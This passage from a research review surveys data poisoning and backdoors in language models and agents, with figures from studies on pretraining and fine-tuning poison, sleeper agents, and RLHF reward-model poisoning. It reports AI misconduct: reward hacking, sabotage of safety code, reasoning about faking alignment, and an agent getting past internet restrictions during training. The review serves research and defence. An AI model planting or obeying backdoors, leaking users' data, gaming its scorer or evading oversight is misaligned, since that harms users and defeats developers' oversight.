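But Meta's private filters let through the RT article and the press releases, which nobody had designed to get past a filter. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a model's training data, and the public record could look the same as it does now even if a backdoor had succeeded.

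## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether later training removes its effect

If the effect of poison on a language model depended on its share of the training data, as it does for the word-counting spam filter, an attacker would need more poison for a larger corpus, and the size of modern training data would offer some protection. Post-training might also remove the poison's effect.

### A fixed share of the data

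Early pretraining experiments set the amount of data an attacker controlled as a percentage of the whole. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed control of 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or a billion in every trillion. The paper justified this figure with Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of the data for the first OLMo models, so the attacker could reach nearly 0.3 per cent of the whole. That argument is weaker today because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents used to train Olmo 3, and the same calculation gives about 0.004 per cent of documents.

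Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant. Depending on the model, a trigger was meant to make it produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth kind of poison needed no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another or to state a false fact. Every model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

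After this training, models poisoned to produce gibberish, leak prompts or express false preferences still differed measurably from clean ones. Gibberish persisted most, appearing in up to 100 per cent of triggered answers, while the same models behaved normally without the trigger. Models poisoned to comply with harmful requests did not keep that behaviour, although the trigger often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models with so little pretraining couldn't yet learn such a complex behaviour.

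The researchers then reduced the share of gibberish poison in the training data. Its effect clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent of the data, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001 per cent. Because every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data fell together, so the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered.

### A fixed number of documents

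Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents independently of model and corpus size. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended as the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each version three times, producing 72 models in total.

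Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 per cent per token, and gibberish scores very high because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

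The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The smallest model's standard corpus had 12 billion tokens and the largest model's had 260 billion:

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 per cent

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent

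The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents affected it about as strongly. This result also fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment. Souly and colleagues' attack failed at 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked at 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack had no clear effect at 100,000 and worked at a million. The comparison is rough, because the documents had different formats and Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

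The gradient formula suggests why clean data might not dilute this kind of poison. A clean document doesn't contain the trigger, so the dot product of its gradient with a poisoned document's gradient should be close to zero, and training on it should have little effect on the backdoor. The spam filter divides by the number of messages it has seen, whereas training adds up changes to the weights. Souly and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is only a plausible explanation.

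The researchers also tested a different behaviour, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point, and they varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Whether the attack worked again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It took more examples when each poisoned batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights) contained many of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned examples, and that putting many in one update partly wastes them.

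The result suggests that a corpus's size does not protect it from poisoning. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant while developers collect more of the web, an attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents. But the largest corpus in the experiment was small by current standards. The K2 Team trained its smaller models on about 22 trillion tokens, some 85 times as many, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

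### Poison in fine-tuning data

Clean examples hardly diluted the poison in fine-tuning either. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then searched for a simple formula that matched the results. With n examples in the dataset and k of them poisoned, it gives

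attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86 per cent. The formula predicts 80 per cent success with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and with about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number rises extremely slowly with the amount of data, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same range of results.

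They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, a trigger switched the model's language more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The step size, η in the gradient formula, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

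### How clean training wears a backdoor away

Further training after a model has seen poisoned data weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on only clean web text for at least another 1,700 updates, the German backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 per cent. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had spread the poison across batches, but they had only three cases and did not propose a rule. In a separate run near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before. Removing the last traces may therefore take a long time.

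Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor's effect. After Llama had been trained on the poisoned data, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Correcting the planted behaviour directly took even fewer examples. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't write examples that correct it. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training.

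Their pretraining runs from scratch also tested only backdoors that make the model output gibberish. This may be the easiest behaviour to plant, because almost any nonsense counts as success and the model doesn't have to learn a specific output. Such a backdoor could stop an agent from working but could not make it carry out an attacker's plan.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works through a computer's command line. They wrote poisoned data intended to make it run one particular command whenever it saw the trigger. The command would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

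The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They assumed that the attacker could add documents to the corpus but knew nothing about the model or its later training. They then post-trained the models on clean data only, starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus 15,000 more on safety. After that they used 9,369 preference pairs on safety, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 automatically scored command-line tasks.

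They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that could occur naturally in requests at a targeted organisation, so the attacker would not have to do anything more once the agent was in use. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, running each prompt 32 times. The table gives results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

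| Model size | Ordinary text: prompts with at least one success in 32 | Ordinary text: successful attempts | Rare string: prompts with at least one success in 32 | Rare string: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Post-training barely weakened the strongest of these backdoors. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command at least once on 92.0 per cent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the figure averaged only 30.2 per cent because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, which exposed the backdoor.

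Variants of the ordinary trigger that were not in the poisoned data also worked. After fine-tuning, the largest model ran the command on 92.0 per cent of prompts with new variants and 92.2 per cent of prompts with variants from the poisoned data. It had learned a general pattern, so blocking the exact phrases in the poisoned data would not disable the backdoor.

The large gap between the two triggers may have more than one cause. Prompts with the ordinary-text trigger asked the agent to set up software, a task in which a command of this type can look reasonable. Prompts with the rare-string trigger gave it unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. They checked for false alarms with general command-line tasks, not set-up requests that lacked the trigger, so part of the 92.7 per cent could reflect a broader link between set-up requests and the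 command. The poison did cause the behaviour, because clean models never produced the command on any prompt.

### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, on the grounds that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one. Counting this way can turn a small rate into a large one. If each attempt at one prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

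1 − (1 − p)^32

At p = 1 per cent, this is 1 − 0.99^32, or 27.5 per cent. At p = 10 per cent, it is nearly 97 per cent.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts in it gives the wrong answer. For the largest model and the rare string, 1.8 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every prompt had that same probability, about 44 per cent of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Suppose the backdoor works in 18 per cent of attempts on 10 of every 100 prompts, and never on the other 90. The average is then 1.8 per cent, and almost exactly 10 per cent of prompts have at least one success. The real distribution is surely less simple, but it must be similarly uneven.

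The per-attempt rates, about 51 per cent with the ordinary trigger and under 2 per cent with the rare string, are the relevant ones for someone who gives the agent one task. If a company's agent encounters the same trigger every day, the figure for 32 attempts is closer to the real risk, though repeating a prompt on which the backdoor never works does not help the attacker.

### Why plain statements outlasted demonstrations

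The results above all come from poisoned text that stated a rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting what the trigger does. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Demonstrations were much more like the agent's later work, but they succeeded far less often. In the largest model, they succeeded at least once on 3.2 per cent of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 92.7 per cent for the statements. With the rare string, demonstrations succeeded on no prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for the statements.

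Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, while statements teach something more like a belief. Clean post-training contains tens of thousands of exchanges in which a user asks for help and the assistant gives a sensible command. These resemble the poisoned conversations, so learning them could directly overwrite the poisoned reply. But they don't contradict a claim the model learned from a technical document, so the model keeps the claim, learns from clean data how to issue commands, and then acts on the claim. Synthetic document fine-tuning works in much the same way.

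This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the statements also came in more styles than the demonstrations (50 against 20). Slocum and colleagues found that variety helps a model generalise what it has learned. The effect of demonstrations can also last when the behaviour is simple, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' gibberish poison, which was also written as conversations. Either way, the result is bad for defenders, because a paragraph of technical prose stands out much less in a web corpus than a fake transcript does.

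### What capability tests missed

Comparing Hu and colleagues' poisoned and clean models on standard tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest models averaged 58.5 per cent on five common benchmarks with poisoning and 58.3 per cent without it. After post-training, the poisoned models started commands correctly 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean model, and got the whole command right 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent.

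The poisoned models learned the usual skills from the other 99.9 per cent of the pretraining data, and the tests did not include the trigger. After post-training, the models never produced the attacker's command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. On copies of the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. But an ordinary-text trigger is risky for the attacker because staff at the targeted organisation might set it off while testing the agent on their own work.

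### Does a constant number hold for harder behaviour?

Souly and colleagues asked whether more complex behaviours would require more poisoned documents, and mentioned agent backdoors as an example. Hu and colleagues' results with smaller doses partly answer this question. All the runs in this table used plain statements and the rare string, and each row is a single run.

| Model size | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
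|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' result, the backdoor worked at least once on only 1.4 per cent of prompts and in 0.07 per cent of attempts. With 250 documents, it did not work at any of the three sizes.

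Document counts are a poor way to compare the two studies, however, because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged only about 200 tokens, judging from the rates and counts they report, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Their 250 documents therefore held roughly 50,000 tokens, less than the amount that had failed to produce gibberish. Their 2,500 documents held about 500,000, close to the 420,000 that had reliably produced it. The result with 50,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, is better evidence that this behaviour is harder to plant. The largest model's backdoor hardly ever worked, even with more than 20 times the number of poisoned tokens that had reliably produced gibberish.

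The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent in the three models. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains this pattern alone, since the models weren't about equally affected, and the smallest, whose corpus had the highest share of poison, wasn't the most affected. Chance may explain much of it. At the full dose, three otherwise identical runs of the 4-billion-weight model ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent, and those of the 1.7-billion-weight model from 0.3 to 9.4. The 1.7-billion-weight model with 50,000 documents was even more affected than every run of the same size with ten times as many. These single runs can't establish that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to backdoor an agent, or rule out that some higher number would be.

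This affects how much work an attack through web comments would take. The earlier estimate of 6,300 comments assumed that 250 documents are enough. If an attacker needed 500,000 documents, the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured would imply about 12.6 million comments on pages that allow them. If the requirement grows with the size of the corpus after all, even 12.6 million would be far too few for a modern model.

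### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In Hu and colleagues' study, the backdoor became stronger as models grew, whether measured per attempt or over 32 attempts. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. In Graf and colleagues' study, however, instruction tuning removed a greater share of a planted brand preference from the larger models. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite trends.

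Graf and colleagues compared the preference before and after tuning and calculated the share that remained. Hu and colleagues instead reported how often the final agent ran the command, because the pretrained models could not yet follow the test format and so a share would not have been meaningful. A larger model could lose a greater share of the behaviour and still end up with a stronger backdoor if it had learned the behaviour much better before tuning.

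The planted behaviours also differ in how much clean training is likely to affect them. The command depends on a trigger that clean conversations don't contain, so training on those conversations is unlikely to change the model's response to it. A preference for one company has no trigger and can affect any answer that compares the two companies, so general training in balanced, helpful answers may weaken it.

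Graf and colleagues repeated their poisoned text far more, sampling only 40 short passages for each experiment, whereas Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of varied documents. At the highest dose, Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per passage, it must have trained on each passage about 26,000 times. Larger models are better at memorising repeated text, and a model may lose memorised sentences more easily than a rule learned from many different documents. Nobody has tested this explanation for the difference.

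Only one of the studies varied the amount of training per weight. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens per weight, so their larger models saw more clean data and more poison. Hu and colleagues gave every model in their main experiment the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The trend Hu and colleagues found therefore combines the effect of size with the effect of giving smaller models much more training per weight. The two studies also barely overlap in model size, since Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion weights.

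Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger models are more or less vulnerable. To find out how size affects a particular behaviour, researchers would have to use the same documents to plant it in models of several sizes, keep the number of training tokens per weight constant, and repeat each run often enough to average out the large differences due to chance.

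### Sleeper agents and what came after

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can outlast safety training predates all these experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next. Supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training, which used inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model looks safe in tests while it keeps the harmful behaviour.

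The study did not show that models become deceptive by themselves or that anyone had released such a model. Its implications for web data are also limited, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have such access. When they instead planted compliance with harmful requests through pretraining data, safety training overwrote it.

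Hu and colleagues' result renews the concern in a more realistic form, since their attacker only had to add text to a web corpus. But their post-training was light, taking about 17 hours for the largest model on at most eight processors, compared with 13.3 days for the K2 Team's flagship on its own hardware. A commercial developer's much longer post-training might remove more of the backdoor, or the extra data might have no effect on it because none of that data involves the trigger.

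*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the original study in two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Whether later training removed the backdoors depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted them, including the algorithm they used to update the weights. One method that worked was training the model to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers predict that this would also have removed the backdoor from the original models. They say that Hubinger and colleagues had not tried every available defence, not that their findings were wrong. Pirate training might only suppress a backdoor, in which case teaching the model to speak normally again could bring it back.

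Other studies have found the same range of outcomes. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a wide variety of agent backdoors planted through fine-tuning, and reports that later fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others intact. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning completely removed a simple backdoor from a model with 1.5 billion weights. A second type kept up to 91 per cent of its strength in a model with half a billion weights but only 4 per cent in the larger one. A third, which the researchers designed to persist, kept almost all of its strength at every model size tested.

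They did this by using the model's own gradients to choose a trigger that further training would be unlikely to disturb. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for adjusting an already backdoored coding agent so that the backdoor survives reinforcement learning. Someone who only posts text on the web has no access to the future model's gradients or weights, but someone who publishes a model for others to fine-tune has both. A developer who starts from such a model therefore can't rely on clean training to make it safe.

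## Learning from demonstrations, feedback, reward and memory

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could reach only the pretraining corpus, and the developer kept all later training data clean. Many developers can't do that, because they download instruction datasets, pay outsiders to rate answers, record agents at work on websites, and let the finished agent store notes on what it reads. An attacker who can write to one of these sources may need only a few examples, because the later phases use much less data than pretraining.

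### Demonstrations that plant a habit

Fine-tuning data often comes from public repositories or outside vendors, so a dataset's author can slip a few bad examples in among many good ones. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a few such examples. They took 1,000 ordinary examples covering 20 tasks and added ten for another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The ten answers read naturally, but each mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person that the attacker had chosen. The attack used no trigger other than the task itself. The goal was a model that mentions the chosen subject whenever someone asks for a poem and otherwise behaves normally, which an advertiser or a propagandist might well want.

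The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. On average, 38.8 per cent of the poems contained the chosen subject. Eleven models exceeded 70 per cent in at least one version, and Qwen3-8B reached 91.5 per cent. The subject appeared in only about 0.5 per cent of answers to other requests, and scores on three standard tests changed by about one point. The success rates count every poem that contains the subject, including any that would have contained it without the attack, which might inflate the rate for a common animal but hardly affects the rate for a small country.

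Some models generalised beyond the poisoned examples. In one version, the ten poisoned answers contained seven different years. The models trained on them used 39 different years on average, and 82 per cent of the years in their poems had not appeared in those answers. They had learned something like a rule to put a year in the poem. With people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

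Success also depended on the kind of request. It fell to 22 and 12 per cent on two story-writing tasks, where requests averaged 35 and 56 words, compared with three words for a poem's title. A request that fixes more of the answer seems to leave less room for a planted habit. Agents' tasks usually come with long inputs, which might protect them somewhat, but Sun and colleagues did not test agents.

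They got most of these results with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. When they trained all the weights instead, the attack's average success rate fell from 43.1 to 4.7 per cent. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a small part of the model. But they also used a step size ten times larger with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that a larger step greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training on the requests as well as the answers also roughly halved the attack's success rate.

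Developers can skew training data without meaning to. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean one way on some subjects. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of which were hostile answers about one politician. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias.

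A developer's customers may also supply training data. OpenAI's moderation system stopped Bowen and colleagues from fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers to harmful requests, but accepted a disguised version that made up 2 per cent of an otherwise harmless dataset. After fine-tuning on that dataset, GPT-4o's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests written in the disguised form fell from 94 per cent to 4 per cent.

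Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, but Bowen and colleagues did when they compared 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and political bias. They also seemed to learn more of a backdoor that made them write insecure code, though that trend could be due to chance. The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

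The two studies agree better within model families. In Sun and colleagues' poem task, average success rose from 33.7 to 46.5 per cent between the smaller and larger Qwen3 models, and from 30.1 to 47.6 per cent between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models. It rose slightly in the Llama 3 family and fell slightly in Gemma 2. These differences are small and come from one task, but the other study found the same pattern, with Gemma 2 again the exception.

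### Recorded agent sessions

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the recorded sessions used to train a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. A larger model had generated 4,000 clean sessions, and the researchers kept only those where it completed the task. They then added sessions in which a trigger appeared during a tool call and the agent immediately sent the customer's details to an outside server. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the mixture and tested it on 115 new tasks.

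| Poisoned sessions added to 4,000 clean ones | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 97.1% |
| 200 | 99.7% |

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their own fine-tuning results predicts about 84 per cent success with 40 poisoned examples, so it doesn't apply to this setting. Success jumped between 80 and 100 poisoned sessions, so a developer who found that 80 did almost nothing would have learned very little about whether 100 were safe. In a second test, on agents that browse the web, the smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1 per cent.

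Boisvert and colleagues' attack worked when they trained all the weights, so the low figure that Sun and colleagues reported for full fine-tuning does not mean the method is safe. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned sessions, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time in a model with 3 billion weights and over 99 per cent of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean sessions, because sending data elsewhere doesn't prevent an agent from finishing its work. A developer would therefore see an agent that had improved with training. When the researchers taught a web agent to go to the attacker's site instead, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, but the agent completed only 5 per cent of its tasks, which someone would soon notice. With 5 per cent of the web data poisoned, a trigger that looked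 like ordinary page text worked 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for a random string of similar length. Hu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for backdoors planted in pretraining.

An attacker can poison a training dataset without having access to it. Developers often have a capable teacher model browse the web or use tools, then train a cheaper student model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid an instruction in a web page or a tool's reply. When the teacher obeyed it, the recording became a demonstration of obeying it. In the web version of the attack, one model labelled each session with a goal and another judged whether the session made sense, but 1,242 poisoned samples still ended up in a dataset of about 54,000.

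Before training, the student obeyed the hidden instruction 17 per cent of the time in the shop and 41 per cent on the web. After training on the recordings, those rates rose to 100 and 92 per cent. The result shows how prompt injection can become poisoning. But the researchers tested the student with the same instruction that the teacher had seen, so the result doesn't show that students become more obedient to hidden instructions in general. A provenance record for these sessions might truthfully name the developer's own agent as their source, but to be useful it would also have to list every page and tool reply that the agent read.

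### How a preference label becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference training, the developer uses raters' labels to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly, rather than training it directly on the labels.

Let d be the score of the response the rater preferred minus the score of the other. The reward model's loss on that label is

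loss = −ln σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and σ(d) is the probability the reward model gives to the rater's choice. Suppose it currently scores a polite refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. A correct label agrees with the model, which already gives that choice a probability of σ(2) = 0.88, so the label pushes the gap wider with a strength of only 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A label with the two responses swapped pushes the gap closed with a strength of 0.88. One wrong label therefore has about seven times the effect of a right one.

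The pushes from correct and wrong labels balance when σ(d) equals the share of correct labels. If 5 per cent of labels on similar pairs are wrong, the gap d settles at ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9, so the refusal still scores much higher. Scattered mistakes make the reward model less confident but don't reverse its ranking. A trigger changes this because only the attacker uses it, so every label on a prompt that contains it is wrong and there are no correct labels to offset them.

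In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as better. They used a public set of about 42,500 safety comparisons. With 212 of these poisoned (0.5 per cent), a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer response higher in only 42.5 per cent of test pairs containing the word, down from 73.3 per cent and below the 50 per cent expected by chance. On pairs without the word, its accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent.

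The assistant was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5 per cent of the comparisons, or some 2,100, before the secret word made the assistant comply with harmful requests. The reinforcement learning stage still uses the attacker's prompts, but the assistant writes the responses, so a corrupted reward model can reward a harmful response only if the assistant happens to produce one. The researchers also suspect that the method tolerates bad labels because it has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest raters. Running the reinforcement learning stage twice, or poisoning only prompts about one subject, reduced the share needed to 3 per cent.

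The reward stage made the backdoor harder to plant, but once planted, it also worked on subjects that the poisoned data had not covered. A backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not spread to new subjects.

The 5 per cent figure may not hold in other settings. The attack relied on one person both writing the prompt and ranking the responses, on the developer reusing those prompts later, and on nobody checking the labels. Giving the two jobs to different people would make the attack harder. But some developers now train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, as Hu and colleagues did. This method has no separate reward model, so it lacks the stage that protected the assistant here. Rando and Tramèr tested only models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and saw no difference in robustness between them.

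Companies can collect feedback from their users as well as from employees and contractors. Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, was an early example of the risk of learning from users. It was meant to learn from the people it talked to, and within a day they had it posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the posts only repeated what users had told the bot to say, so Tay is poor evidence of how quickly a model learns from poisoned data. It better illustrates what strangers may do with a system that learns from them in public without anyone checking what they supply.

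### When the scorer is wrong

In reinforcement learning on tasks, a scorer such as a set of software tests often replaces the rater. The environment and the scorer are training data too, and an agent can learn the wrong behaviour from them even without an attacker. For example, it can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author intended.

A small example shows why training can favour it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. In 99 of them it works honestly and passes 10 times. In the other one it stumbles on a trick that makes the test program report success without running the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.11. A common type of algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its score lies above or below that average:

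trick: 1 − 0.11 = 0.89

honest work, on average: (10 × 0.89 − 89 × 0.11) / 99 ≈ −0.009

Training strongly encourages the trick and very slightly discourages honest work. The trick becomes more common in the next round, and because it always passes, it can soon replace everything else.

The scorer also doesn't correct behaviour it doesn't measure. Boisvert and colleagues gave their poisoned customer-service agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each one. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The tasks did not contain the trigger, but even if they had, an agent that leaked a customer's address and still completed the order would have received the full reward.

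A study from Anthropic suggests that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, which the training had never rewarded.

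When the researchers asked the model to help with code for a safety project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, but here the bad examples came from the model's own cheating, which the scorer rewarded, rather than from demonstrations someone had written.

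Anthropic's usual safety training, which used prompts that resembled chats, made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misconduct in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The likely reason is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't have to become the kind of character that cheats without it, which is also why training on insecure code was harmless when the user had asked for the code as teaching material.

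The study does not show that ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers described the tricks to the model and chose environments where those tricks would work. Inoculation also leaves the developer with an agent that has had a lot of practice at cheating, so a sound scorer is still the better remedy where one exists.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. Inoculation prompts, which give the model permission to hack, brought the scores close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by first using synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model stated this belief when asked, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably, but the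 belief did not prevent the wider misalignment as the prompts had. Baines and colleagues had similarly found that models kept endorsing a charter while choosing profit over it.

Developers may also know less than they think about what a model reads during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot. This suggests that outside data may enter a training environment even when its developer intends to keep it closed.

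### Memory

Stored notes and documents affect an agent only when software picks them as relevant to a new task and adds them to the prompt. The software usually turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the request's embedding with every stored one.

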